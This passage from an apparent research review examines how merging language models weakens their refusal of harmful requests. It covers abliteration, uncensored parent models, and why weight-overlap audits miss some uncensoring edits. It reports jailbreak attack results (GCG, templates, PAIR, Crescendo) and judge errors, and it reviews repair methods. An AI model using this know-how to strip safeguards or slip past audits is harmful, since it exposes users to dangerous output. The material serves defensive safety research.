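| (5, 0) | 4 | (3.2, 2.4) | 0.64 |
| (−3, 4) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 5 | (4, 3) | 1 |
| (−4, −3) | −5 | (−4, −3) | 1 |
| (0.04, 0.03) | 0.05 | (0.04, 0.03) | 1 |

The vectors (4, 3) and (−4, −3) change the weights in opposite directions, so if one weakens refusal, the other may strengthen it. Both have an overlap of 1 because squaring removes the sign. The vector (0.04, 0.03) also has an overlap of 1, although it is one hundredth as long as (4, 3) and might have no visible effect.

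Ma and colleagues checked that their subspace affects refusal by removing its strongest direction from Qwen2.5-7B. The ASR rose from 0.20 to 0.64, while scores fell from 0.80 to 0.79 on GSM8K and from 0.74 to 0.73 on MMLU. This test amounts to repeating the abliteration, so a large effect was to be expected, but it confirms that deleting this direction is one way to remove refusal.

They then measured the overlap of each parent before merging it.

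| Parent | Reference model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Abliterated | Qwen, Llama, Mistral | 0.992–0.993 |
| Mathematics | Qwen, Llama, Mistral | 0.0011–0.0012 |
| Coding | Qwen | 0.0012 |
| Medicine, finance, law | Qwen | 0.0011–0.0012 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | Qwen | 0.034 |

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap of 0.99, which looks decisive next to 0.001, comes partly from the way they built the subspace. Their other measurements suggest that nearly all of it does. The eight strongest directions hold between 99.2% and 99.4% of the difference between each of these reference models and its abliterated version. A parent identical to that abliterated version would get exactly this overlap, even if the subspace had nothing to do with safety.

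The specialists' overlaps of 0.001 are about what an unrelated change would produce. A weight matrix in a model of this size typically has several thousand output directions, and a random change spread evenly over 4,000 of them would put 8/4,000, or 0.002, of its squared length into any eight. A low overlap means only that the parent did not make this particular edit. It could still have damaged refusal in another way.

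#### A broader subspace separates nothing

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked whether any such subspace separates harmful changes from useful ones. They used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights, and built their subspaces from much broader differences. They subtracted the pre-trained model's weights from those of either the instruction-tuned model or a version they had trained only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models further on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and measured how much of each change lay inside the subspaces.

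Harmful and useful changes overlapped equally with the subspaces, and no more than with random subspaces of the same size. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of a change along the top directions, that part affected behavior more than a random part with the same squared length. But this held for math skill as well as harmfulness, so they concluded that any update along these directions has a large effect.

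Researchers also tried to remove the harmful effects of fine-tuning on data with 20% harmful examples. They deleted the part of the resulting weight change along the top directions. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they deleted random directions, but math scores fell faster.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ponkshe and colleagues built their subspaces from instruction tuning, which teaches a model many things at once, so the subspaces reflect all of them. Abliteration makes one edit. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest direction of the abliteration difference is about 90 times as strong as the next, so Ma and colleagues' subspace identifies that edit well. Neither paper found a region of weight space that contains harm in general.

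#### A dangerous parent with almost no overlap

Ma and colleagues merged Qwen with Orion, an uncensored parent whose maker had used further training instead of abliteration. Orion's overlap was only 0.001, the same as the mathematics parent's, but merging it at λ = 0.6 still raised the static ASR from 0.20 to 0.47. The abliterated parent with an overlap of 0.99 produced nearly the same ASR, 0.46.

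They went on to measure six public uncensored versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and merged four of them into the reference model with task arithmetic.

| Uncensored model | Overlap | ASR alone | ASR of the merge (λ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| huihui-ai abliterated-v2 (same recipe as the subspace) | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Josiefied abliterated-v2 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| nerd-uncensored-v1.0 | 0.29 | 0.67 | not merged |
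| Josiefied abliterated-v1 | 0.003 | 0.21 | no increase |
| nerd-uncensored-v1.1 | 0.002 | 0.42 | not merged |
| Orion (further training) | 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

No overlap threshold separates the parents that weaken refusal from those that do not. Any cutoff low enough to flag Orion would also flag every ordinary specialist and Josiefied v1, which hardly weakened refusal. The rank correlation between overlap and the model's own ASR is 0.31, which could easily occur by chance with six models. The most damaging merge came from Josiefied v2, which has a third of the huihui-ai model's overlap.

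The recipe explains much of the variation in overlap. Two versions of Josiefied from the same maker differ a hundredfold in overlap. Ma and colleagues mention a similar limit in Hurtado (2026), whose audit of published models' weights caught abliteration by a known recipe but missed edits that used several directions.

The harmless parents also include a counterexample. Mistral's and Qwen's mathematics parents have the same overlap, 0.0012, but the ASR rose by about 17 points on Mistral and fell on Qwen. The Alpaca parent has a higher overlap, 0.034, and raised Qwen's ASR from 0.20 to 0.28. When Ma and colleagues deleted the part of the change inside the subspace, as their repair method SubSafe-Merge does, the ASR was still 0.29, so the damage came from the other 97% of the change.

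### The size of the change

Another possible explanation is the size of the weight changes. The best evidence for it comes from the Gemma-3-1B experiment, in which the merged model kept its refusal behavior but lost the skill of grading harm. Choudhary and colleagues measured the length of both task vectors in every layer. Training to refuse had moved the weights by 0.84 to 1.41, and training to grade by 0.20 to 0.35. The vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so opposite changes canceling out does not by itself explain the loss of grading.

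When two changes are at right angles and one is four times as long as the other, the longer one contributes 16/17, or 94%, of the squared length of their sum. If it is five times as long, it contributes 96%. Linear averaging at equal weights halves both changes, so the Gemma merge kept half of the grading change however long the refusal change was. The two presumably compete in the model's answers, because a medical prompt gets either a refusal or a grade, and the halved push toward refusing was still much larger than the halved push toward grading.

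TIES favors the larger change more directly. When two parents change a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the larger change. TIES kept the refusing parent's change in 73.5% of these conflicts, compared with about half if neither parent had an advantage. Choudhary and colleagues say trimming also favors the larger change, but TIES as Yadav and colleagues describe it trims each task vector separately. Both parents therefore keep the same number of changes, and size matters only when the method chooses which sign to keep.

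The rerun with equal training data tests this account because the refusing parent's weights changed less in it. The share that moved by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%. The merged models also refused less, but the fact that the new parent itself refused less could explain that too.

Choudhary and colleagues also searched for the attention heads that each model needs, which are components that pass information between positions in the text. The refusing parent needed 63 of 104 heads and the grading parent needed 76, with 46 in common. In the linear merge, 82% of the heads that only the refusing parent needed were still necessary, compared with 43% of those that only the grading parent needed. With equal training data, this difference largely disappeared, as expected if the size explanation is right.

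However, the share of heads a merge retained did not closely predict its behavior. In the original DARE-TIES merge, only 5 of the 17 heads specific to refusal were still necessary, but the model refused 85.3% of jailbreaks. Every merge retained 49–65% of the heads that had been needed for grading, but none could grade. A head can stay important in a merged model even though its altered weights no longer perform its original function.

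Among the uncensored parents that Ma and colleagues tested, the size of a task vector was a poor general predictor of how much it weakened refusal. Orion's task vector was only 0.12 times as long as τ_safe, yet it raised the ASR by 27 points, while Josiefied v1's was 0.96 times as long and did not raise it. Fine-tuning on a harmless specialty can also move the weights a long way, as the medicine fine-tune did at 0.78 times the length of τ_safe.

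Each of these merges added only one parent, so there was no second task vector to outweigh. The length of a task vector may matter more when a merge adds several parents, as the Gemma merges did. In those merges, the parent trained to refuse had the longer vector, and Choudhary and colleagues did not test an uncensored parent. Yu and colleagues found that continued pre-training can move weights about fifteen times as far as ordinary fine-tuning. A specialist with that much training could outweigh a safer parent in the same merge, but the Gemma experiment does not test this.

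### The model that the specialist started from

MAmmoTH and OpenBioLLM are specialist models that nobody advertised as uncensored, yet merging them with chat models reduced safety in Hammoud and colleagues' experiments. A possible reason is the model each specialist was trained from. Hammoud and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama models as reference models. By the algebra of task vectors, merging in a specialist trained directly from the pre-trained model removes a fraction λ of the reference model's instruction tuning. Unless the specialist's own training also taught refusal, nothing replaces what was removed. Merging in a specialist trained from the instruction-tuned model does not cause this loss.

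The model cards fit this explanation. According to the biomedical model's card, Hugging Face's *Llama3 OpenBioLLM 8B*, the developers fine-tuned Meta-Llama-3-8B, the pre-trained form, on a medical instruction dataset and a general collection of ranked answers. The card's instructions also call for the prompt format of the instruct version of Llama 3, so a reader who looked only at the format could wrongly conclude that the model was built from that version.

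The evidence for MAmmoTH is a little weaker. The Hugging Face card for *MAmmoTH2 7B Plus*, a related model with further training, lists "Mistral" as the base of MAmmoTH2-7B and states that the makers started from the "original" models. That almost certainly means a pre-trained Mistral, though the card does not name the exact version.

If two specialists descend from the pre-trained model, each removes its own fraction of the instruction tuning, leaving a share of 1 − λ₁ − λ₂. If both coefficients are 0.6, the share is −0.2, and the merge lies beyond the pre-trained model on the side away from instruction tuning. This might be how some of Hammoud and colleagues' three-parent merges became less safe than every parent. However, it would require large coefficients, and the formula leaves out how TIES and DARE-TIES process the task vectors. Behavior outside the range between two models is also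 hard to predict. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* blended instruction-tuned models with their pre-trained forms and found that going past the instruction-tuned end, with a coefficient above 1, ruined performance.

This explanation is an inference from the parents' ancestry and has only indirect support. In the same blending experiments, scores on the toxicity test fell as the share of instruction tuning fell, although that test does not measure refusal. Song and Zheng describe the reverse, in which researchers used merging to restore safety that fine-tuning had damaged. The mathematics parents that did no harm to Qwen and Llama had started from those same instruction-tuned models.

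Ancestry cannot explain everything, even if the inference is right. OpenBioLLM and MAmmoTH both appear to descend from pre-trained models, but the Mistral merge lost a far larger share of its safety than the Llama merge when both used TIES. Abliterated models, by contrast, start from an instruction-tuned model, and their makers then remove refusal on purpose. A cleaner test would train the same specialist twice, once from a pre-trained model and once from its instruction-tuned version, and merge both into the same reference model. None of the experiments described so far includes that pair.

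### The strength of the reference model's own safety training

None of these explanations easily accounts for Mistral. Its mathematics parent started from the instruction-tuned model, had almost no overlap with the safety subspace and was trained with the same recipe as the others, yet it did as much damage as the uncensored parent. Ma and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's weak safety training, which they connect to earlier findings that many models' refusals depend on the first few words of the answer, so a small disturbance there can turn a refusal into compliance.

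"Weak" here means a high ASR before merging, but that number does not correctly rank the other models by how much safety they lose when merged. Qwen2.5-14B started out safer than Qwen2.5-7B, yet its mathematics merge lost six points of safety at λ = 0.6, while the smaller model's merge lost none. An uncensored parent raised the ASR by 30 points on Phi-4-mini and by only 13 on Llama, although both started at similar levels. Mistral, the weakest of the six, had one of the smallest increases with an uncensored parent, perhaps because so many of its refusals were already gone.

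The shape of the safety subspace does not distinguish the models either. Ma and colleagues found that the strongest direction of τ_safe was 76.6 times as strong as the next in Llama and 76.2 times in Mistral, although the mathematics parent weakened refusal in only one of the two. Across five reference models, no measure of the subspace's shape predicted which ones would resist adaptive attacks.

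### Predicting how much safety a merge will lose

Measuring size as well as direction would avoid one obvious flaw of the overlap. In *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) define alignment drift as the length of the part of a merge's change inside an alignment subspace. A tiny change then counts as tiny even if all of it lies inside the subspace. They choose the subspace with Fisher information, which rates each direction by how strongly a small step along it alters the model's output. In their two-weight illustration, a step of 1 counts as 9 along the sensitive direction and as 1 along the other. They use drift as a penalty while merging. As a forecast, it would still miss harm outside the chosen subspace, which is where Orion's damage lay in Ma and colleagues' tests.

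Ma and colleagues tried to predict how much a merge would raise ASR under an adaptive attack. For each merge they recorded the overlap, the relative length of the task vector, the rate of sign conflicts and how evenly the overlap was spread across layers. They fitted a model to the merges of two reference models and tested it on those of the third. Its rankings were no better than those from shuffled data. With three reference models and two added parents, the experiment could have missed a real but moderate relationship, and they do not claim to have a working predictor.

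Testing the parent directly works better than examining its weights, as Ma and colleagues say, but it doesn't show how much refusal the merge will lose. The simplest estimate assumes that ASR changes linearly with λ, so a merge at λ = 0.6 should have an ASR 60% of the way from the reference model's to the parent's. For Qwen, this gives 0.44 with the huihui-ai parent and 0.46 with Orion, close to the measured 0.46 and 0.47. For Josiefied v2 it gives 0.49, but the measured value was 0.62. For Llama with its abliterated parent it gives 0.39, but the measured value was 0.30. None of these studies provides a measure, from weights or from tests of the parents, that could have shown before merging which estimates would be accurate.

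## Whether static tests predict how a merge behaves under attack

Nobody can yet predict a merge's safety from its parents, so the merge itself has to be tested. Most research on merging and safety has used static tests. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tested its safety-aware merging method by scoring answers to two fixed collections of harmful requests. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) presents another such method and leaves jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past refusal, to future work. But attackers can reword a request that failed, so a merge that refuses the plain version may still be unsafe.

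### Why a disguise can work

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers one explanation. The researchers compared safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models with their pre-trained versions and found that the two differed mainly in how they chose the first few tokens (words or word pieces) of an answer. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. The pre-trained version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers began its answers with a stock refusal phrase, that share fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.

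A model without safety training behaves almost safely if its answer starts as a refusal. Conversely, once an answer had begun without a refusal, the harmfulness rate of the safety-trained models could rise from near zero to more than half. A test with plain requests mostly checks whether the answer opens with a refusal. If disguising a request prevents that opening, little else stops the model from giving a harmful answer.

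A second explanation is that recognizing harm and refusing are separate processes inside the model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found one direction in a model's internal activity that makes it treat a harmless request as harmful, and another that tends to produce a refusal directly. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge in certain layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the model recognizes the harm.

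Neither explanation involves merging, so a reference model may have the weakness before anyone merges it. Llama and Qwen both have the separation of harm and refusal, but Llama resists attack much better, so the separation doesn't explain why models differ.

### Three reference models under the same attack

Ma and colleagues suspected that merging might weaken the deeper part of safety training but leave the opening words of refusals intact, so that static tests would miss the damage. They drew 50 of the 400 HarmBench requests at random and gave each one to every model twice, once unaltered and once with GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for adversarial text. Every model was tested with the same limit of 100 search steps per request and the same two-judge rule. GCG took about 3.5 minutes per request, so running all 400 requests on all 120 merges would have taken 2,800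 hours on one graphics processor. They therefore tested 21 configurations, using task arithmetic for the merges.

Each cell gives the ASR on plain requests, then under GCG.

| Configuration | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model alone | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Mathematics, λ = 0.2 | 0.24 → 0.38 | 0.08 → 0.06 | 0.54 → 0.58 |
| Mathematics, λ = 0.6 | 0.10 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.12 | 0.64 → 0.54 |
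| Mathematics, λ = 1.0 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.58 → 0.56 |
| Uncensored, λ = 0.2 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.24 → 0.30 | 0.52 → 0.66 |
| Uncensored, λ = 0.6 | 0.52 → 0.54 | 0.30 → 0.34 | 0.58 → 0.68 |
| Uncensored, λ = 1.0 | 0.66 → 0.58 | 0.42 → 0.34 | 0.68 → 0.60 |

At λ = 0.6, the Qwen mathematics merge gave five harmful answers to the 50 plain requests and the Llama mathematics merge gave three, which is no real difference. Under attack, Qwen gave 14 and Llama gave six. Raising the attack budget to 500 steps widened the gap, with harmful-answer rates of 0.40 for Qwen and 0.12 for Llama. Mistral's merges were already unsafe on plain requests, and the attack added about one point on average.

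In the first row, Qwen alone had an ASR of 0.48 under attack, higher than any of its mathematics merges. This makes it less likely that merging caused the hidden damage. Ma and colleagues accept that merges often inherit the weakness from the reference model.

Across the 21 configurations, the static and GCG rates have a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, so models that often answer plain harmful requests also tend to answer attacked ones. The paper's conclusion that static safety does not predict resistance to attack is therefore too strong. However, the static test did fail to distinguish Qwen's safe-looking merges from Llama's.

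### Templates and three more reference models

The template test supports their conclusion better. The model receives each request in six fixed versions, including the plain request, and the judges score the answer that looks least like a refusal. Ma and colleagues ran the test on additional reference models, with the merges at λ = 0.6.

| Reference model | Static ASR, mathematics merge | Template ASR, reference model alone | Template ASR, mathematics merge | Template ASR, uncensored merge | GCG ASR, mathematics merge |
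|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

Among the mathematics merges, a low static ASR did not predict how a model would respond to disguised requests. Gemma's had the lowest static ASR of the six reference models' merges, 0.02, but an ASR of 0.60 with templates. Phi-4-mini's had an ASR of 0.14 both in the static test and with templates. Llama's mathematics merges reached 0.22 to 0.24.

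Most of this weakness was also there before merging. Gemma alone had a template ASR of 0.64 and Qwen2.5-7B alone had 0.76. Even a repair that returned Qwen's uncensored merge to its original static ASR left its template ASR at 0.76. Phi-4-mini is the clear exception. Its template ASR rose from 0.16 alone to 0.72 after merging with an uncensored parent, while its static ASR rose less, from 0.12 to 0.42. When Qwen2.5-14B was merged with the harmless mathematics parent, the template attack succeeded on eight more requests out of 50, but GCG succeeded on five fewer. These samples are too small to show whether the mathematics parent did any harm.

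Comparing six tries with one would normally be unfair. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on mismatches like this. Ma and colleagues therefore scored each template separately on Qwen's mathematics merge. One template reached 0.74 and another 0.62, while the other four versions, including the plain request, stayed between 0.06 and 0.14. Sending each request once, in the most effective template, would have exposed this merge's weakness with about as much effort as a static test. The plain wording hid the weakness, and a fixed list of requests is adequate if some of them are disguised. The most effective template may differ for other models, though, and Ma and colleagues could identify this one only after running all six.

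### How firm the results are

Before the experiment, Ma and colleagues decided to claim a uniform gap between attack and static rates only if it averaged more than 15 points and its confidence interval excluded 10. The gap was not uniform, and it averaged only 5 points over the 21 configurations. They instead reported the difference between reference models, and disclosed both this change and that an earlier, non-random choice of requests had inflated the gap to about 25 points. Because they chose this conclusion after seeing the data, it needs confirmation on new models. The three added models confirm the difference with templates but not with GCG.

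The intervals are wide. At λ = 0.6, the 95% interval for the attacked mathematics merge runs from 0.17 to 0.42 on Qwen and from 0.06 to 0.24 on Llama, so the two overlap. Comparing the same requests before and after the attack is more sensitive. On that Qwen merge, eight requests went from a safe answer to a harmful one, and none went the other way. If each change were equally likely in either direction, the probability of such a one-sided result would be

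$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 \approx 0.008$$

Ma and colleagues did not adjust for having tested 21 configurations. A strict adjustment multiplies the p-value by 21, to about 0.16, so the result for a single merge is no longer convincing. Their pooled estimate for Qwen's mathematics merges, a gap of 17 points with an interval of 9 to 25, is more reliable. The gap grows to 25 points without the copyright requests, so the scoring problem that made some merges look safer did not cause it.

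A more serious difficulty is that the models' ranking depends on the attack. Among the mathematics merges of the three added models, Phi-4-mini is the most vulnerable to GCG, followed by Qwen2.5-14B and then Gemma, but in the template test Phi-4-mini is the least vulnerable by a wide margin. Ma and colleagues argue that a 100-step GCG search works unevenly across model families and that the template results are more faithful. Their argument is persuasive for Gemma, which fails 60% of template requests and so is not robust, but less so for Phi-4-mini, which they call robust even though GCG succeeded on 16 of 50 requests.

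Two other attacks had lower success rates. PAIR, which uses a second language model to revise requests, succeeded 16% of the time on Qwen and 8% on Llama. Crescendo, which works over several turns, succeeded 20% of the time on Qwen alone and 14% on its uncensored merge. Yet that merge gave harmful answers to 46% of plain requests in the full static test. Both attacks used small local models to write the requests. A low success rate under a weak attack is not evidence of safety, because a real attacker could just ask plainly.

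### Errors by the judges

All these rates depend on classifiers. Ma and colleagues' two-judge rule disagreed with the human label on 16% of the answers they checked (kappa 0.66). Errors at that rate are unlikely to explain the difference between 0.70 and 0.22, but they could easily produce a difference of a few points.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much larger check, with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models under five types of attack. The four judges it tested included both classifiers that Ma and colleagues used. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. For direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the HarmBench classifier was right as little as 45% of the time.

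These figures overstate the problem for an ordinary test. People labeled only answers that another classifier had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out obvious refusals, which judges get right. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the flagged answers were harmful (its printed percentages appear to be swapped). But the judges' accuracy varied with the model and the attack, which can distort a comparison between two models even if the same judge scores both.

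Requiring two judges to agree helps less than one might expect, because the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were almost unanimous on some requests and still wrong. The paper's strongest examples of inflated ASR come from attacks that make many attempts and count as successful if a judge flags any answer. Ma and colleagues' tests limit this kind of inflation. Their GCG test generated one final answer per request, and their template test picked the answer to score by searching for refusal phrases, not by using a judge. The roughly threefold difference between Qwen and Llama also remained when Ma and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier alone.

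Judges can also miss harm. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to an answer, such as to its style, could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful answers that a judge missed. Merging can change a model's style, so part of an apparent safety gain or loss may come from the judge. Switching to another classifier is not a simple remedy. *MultiBreak* (2026), which presents a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, checked judges against human ratings and found that Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT-based judge made fewer such errors but agreed less with people overall.

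### Whether testing the parents is enough

Merges inherit much from their parents, so testing the parents would have given useful warnings here. A template test of Gemma or either Qwen model before merging would have revealed the weakness that their merges later showed, and static tests of the uncensored parents had already identified the dangerous ones.

However, a merge can be unsafe even when all of its parents test well. Some of Hammoud and colleagues' merges were less safe than all of their parents, and the damage from an uncensored parent did not grow in proportion to λ. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can build parents that pass safety tests individually but produce an unsafe merge. Testing only the parents may not save work either, because a merge of seven models has seven parents to test. Parent tests are useful for rejecting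 a parent early and for tracing a weakness to its source, but the finished merge still needs its own test.

### What a sound test would include

A sound test would put the same requests to the merge and to each of its parents, including the reference model, with the same system prompt, generation settings and judges. Without the result for Gemma alone, the template ASR of 0.60 for its merge would look like damage from merging.

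The requests should include plain and disguised versions. He and colleagues provide a possible starting point, with 410 requests from HarmBench, 1,730 from WildGuardTest and about 15,000 role-play prompts. Fixed requests like these take little compute to run, so there is little reason to stop at 50 when hundreds are practical. The test should also include at least one adaptive attack, since Phi-4-mini did well against templates but worse against GCG. Every model should face the same number of attempts.

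People should also read a sample of each model's answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirm as harmful. If a judge flags 120 of 400 answers and people confirm three quarters of the flagged answers they read, the rate falls from 0.30 to 0.225. This corrects only for harmless answers that the judge flagged, so the sample should also include unflagged answers to catch harmful ones it missed.

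Tests need to include harmless requests because a model can lower its attack success rate (ASR) by refusing too much, as the merges by Choudhary and colleagues illustrate. XSTest, which He and colleagues include, has 450 prompts for checking whether a model does this.

Finally, the test needs capability scores for each skill the merge is meant to combine and for general abilities such as reasoning. Choudhary and colleagues measured harm grading and refusal but not general reasoning or factual knowledge, so their results don't show whether the merges remained useful for anything else. Capability scores also help in interpreting attack results, since a damaged merge may withstand a disguised request only because it can no longer follow the request.

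## Methods that restore safety by choosing parents and merge weights

When a merged model fails a safety test, its maker can replace the unsafe parent or give it less weight, but the merge may then lose the skill that parent was chosen for. Several research groups have instead built safety into the merge by adding a task vector for safety, merging in a model that refuses harmful requests well, or using refusals to choose the merge coefficients.

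### Adding a safety vector to a damaged model

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, set out to repair single fine-tunes. Their method, RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic), adds a safety vector to a model that fine-tuning has made less safe:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{tuned}}+\gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}},\qquad \delta_{\text{safe}}=\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{unaligned}}$$

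The aligned model is the safety-trained chat model that the fine-tune started from. The unaligned model is a copy of it trained on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers. Subtracting the pre-trained model instead would need no extra training, but the difference would also contain everything else the model learned from instruction tuning. Ma and colleagues later built their τ_safe the same way, using an abliterated copy as the unaligned model.

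Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that fine-tuning makes a useful change and also subtracts *c* times the safety vector, δ_safe. Their repair adds γδ_safe, which leaves −(*c* − γ)δ_safe, so the damage cancels if γ equals *c*. Nobody knows *c*, and Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout. The assumption is doubtful, since Ma and colleagues traced most of the damage from an Alpaca fine-tune to changes outside their safety subspace. The repair could still work by pushing the model toward refusal, whatever caused the damage.

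The RESTA paper tests the method on five fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one each for Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, code, and mathematics. Before fine-tuning, the chat model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the questions in HarmfulQA, a dataset not used to make the safety vector. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised the average to 18.2%, and RESTA reduced it to 5.9%. Full fine-tuning raised the average to 10.6%, and RESTA returned it to 1.5%. RESTA lowered task scores by about 2.4% for the LoRA fine-tunes and 0.5% for the full fine-tunes.

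The repair carried over less well to other languages. On Vietnamese translations of another set of harmful questions, it reduced the LoRA fine-tunes' rate from 53.6% to 27.4%, still above the original chat model's 10.2%. None of the reported tests measured refusals of harmless questions. This omission matters because the merges by Choudhary and colleagues showed that a large refusal vector can weaken another skill.

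### Searching for coefficients with refusals in the data

Hammoud and colleagues had found that tuning merge coefficients for accuracy alone could make a merge less safe than all of its parents. Their remedy keeps the automatic tuning and adds refusals to the data that guide it:

1. An uncensored model writes harmful questions, because safety-trained parents may refuse to write them.
2. Every parent answers every question. Llama Guard 2 identifies the refusals, and the procedure keeps one of them at random. It discards any question that no parent refused.
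3. Each specialist writes questions in its own field and answers them. The main experiments used 1,000 harmful questions and 1,000 specialist ones.
4. EvoMM searches for the coefficients whose merge best reproduces both sets of answers.

The search in step 4 amounts to solving

$$\min_{\lambda}\; C_{\text{safety}}(\lambda)+\alpha\,C_{\text{domain}}(\lambda)$$

Each *C* is a cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the merged model assigns to the next token of the stored answer. Hammoud and colleagues write both terms with the opposite sign, so their version has to be maximized, although they call it a loss. The factor α sets how much the specialist answers count, and they chose 0.3.

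Suppose one merge gives every refusal token a probability of 0.8 and every specialist token 0.5. With α = 0.3, its total is 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.69 = 0.43. A merge with the two probabilities swapped gets 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.76. The search selects the lower total, which here belongs to the merge that refuses well. At α = 3 it would select the merge that does better on specialist tokens.

LM-Cocktail uses the same data but scores only the parents. It turns their cross-entropies into weights with the softmax function:

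$$\lambda_i=\frac{e^{-C_i}}{\sum_j e^{-C_j}}$$

Two parents with cross-entropies of 1 and 2 would get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The less safe parent always gets some weight, and the method doesn't measure how the merged model behaves.

The table gives alignment scores. The ordinary merges are those with the most accurate settings from a grid.

| Parents (safest parent's score) | Method | Ordinary merge | Tuned for accuracy alone | Tuned with refusals |
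|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, OpenBioLLM (97.9) | TIES | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| | DARE-TIES | 89.3 | 80.1 | 96.1 |
| | SLERP | 82.3 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| | LM-Cocktail | – | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH (91.5) | TIES | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| | DARE-TIES | 72.9 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| | SLERP | 75.1 | 71.9 | 77.6 |
| | LM-Cocktail | – | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH (91.6) | TIES | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 |
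| | DARE-TIES | 72.8 | 48.3 | 81.1 |
| | LM-Cocktail | – | 62.3 | 65.3 |

Adding refusals improved safety in every row. The most striking gains, from 79.8 to 96.0 and from 49.1 to 76.6, are relative to a search without refusals, which had reduced safety. Compared with the ordinary TIES merges, safety improved by 6.7 points for Llama and OpenBioLLM and by 0.1 for the three-parent merge. For both pairs, EvoMM with refusals kept accuracy within 0.7 points of the ordinary merges.

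The side experiment with real benchmark questions gives a better estimate of what the refusals contribute. Adding real harmful questions to the tuning data raised the score of the TIES merge of Llama and OpenBioLLM from 89.7 to 96.2.

Including refusals is not enough if they carry too little weight. With α = 1, the same merge scored 88.9 for alignment, slightly below the ordinary merge, with no gain in accuracy. The number of questions mattered less, with sets of 200, 500 and 1,000 giving scores of 95.6, 93.0 and 96.0. More data should not lower the score, so the dip at 500 suggests that the search results vary by about three points from run to run, which is as large as several of the gains in the table. Llama Guard 2 both chose the refusals for tuning and judged the final merges, which may make the results look better than they are.

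No merge matched its safest parent, and the Mistral merges stayed more than ten points below theirs. Hammoud and colleagues state the main condition, that at least one parent must be well aligned, and recommend testing every parent's alignment before merging. If every parent complies with harmful requests, step 2 yields no refusals to learn from.

### Adding the specialist's whole change to a chat model

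MergeAlign does without both the safety data and the search. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, measure two task vectors from the same pre-trained model, one leading to a specialist and the other to the general chat model, and add both:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}+\tau_{\text{domain}}+\tau_{\text{align}}$$

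The paper calls this interpolation, but it is a plain sum. Since θ_pre + τ_align is the chat model, the result is the chat model plus everything the specialist learned. Unlike a merge that uses the specialist's difference from the chat model, this one subtracts none of the instruction tuning.

Thakkar and colleagues tested it on medical and financial versions of Llama-3-8B, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the chat model. The table gives average scores on five tests in each field and the percentage of safe answers to two sets of harmful prompts. One set has 3,021 prompts from BeaverTails, and the other has 659 from a red-teaming collection, in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers.

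| Model | Medical score | Safe: BeaverTails | Safe: red team | Financial score | Safe: BeaverTails | Safe: red team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 58.1 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| Specialist | 61.4 | 67.8 | 29.7 | 74.5 | 79.7 | 53.0 |
| Specialist after safety training | 59.8 | 81.5 | 45.8 | 74.1 | 83.7 | 49.6 |
| SLERP merge | 62.2 | 95.5 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 96.3 | 92.4 |
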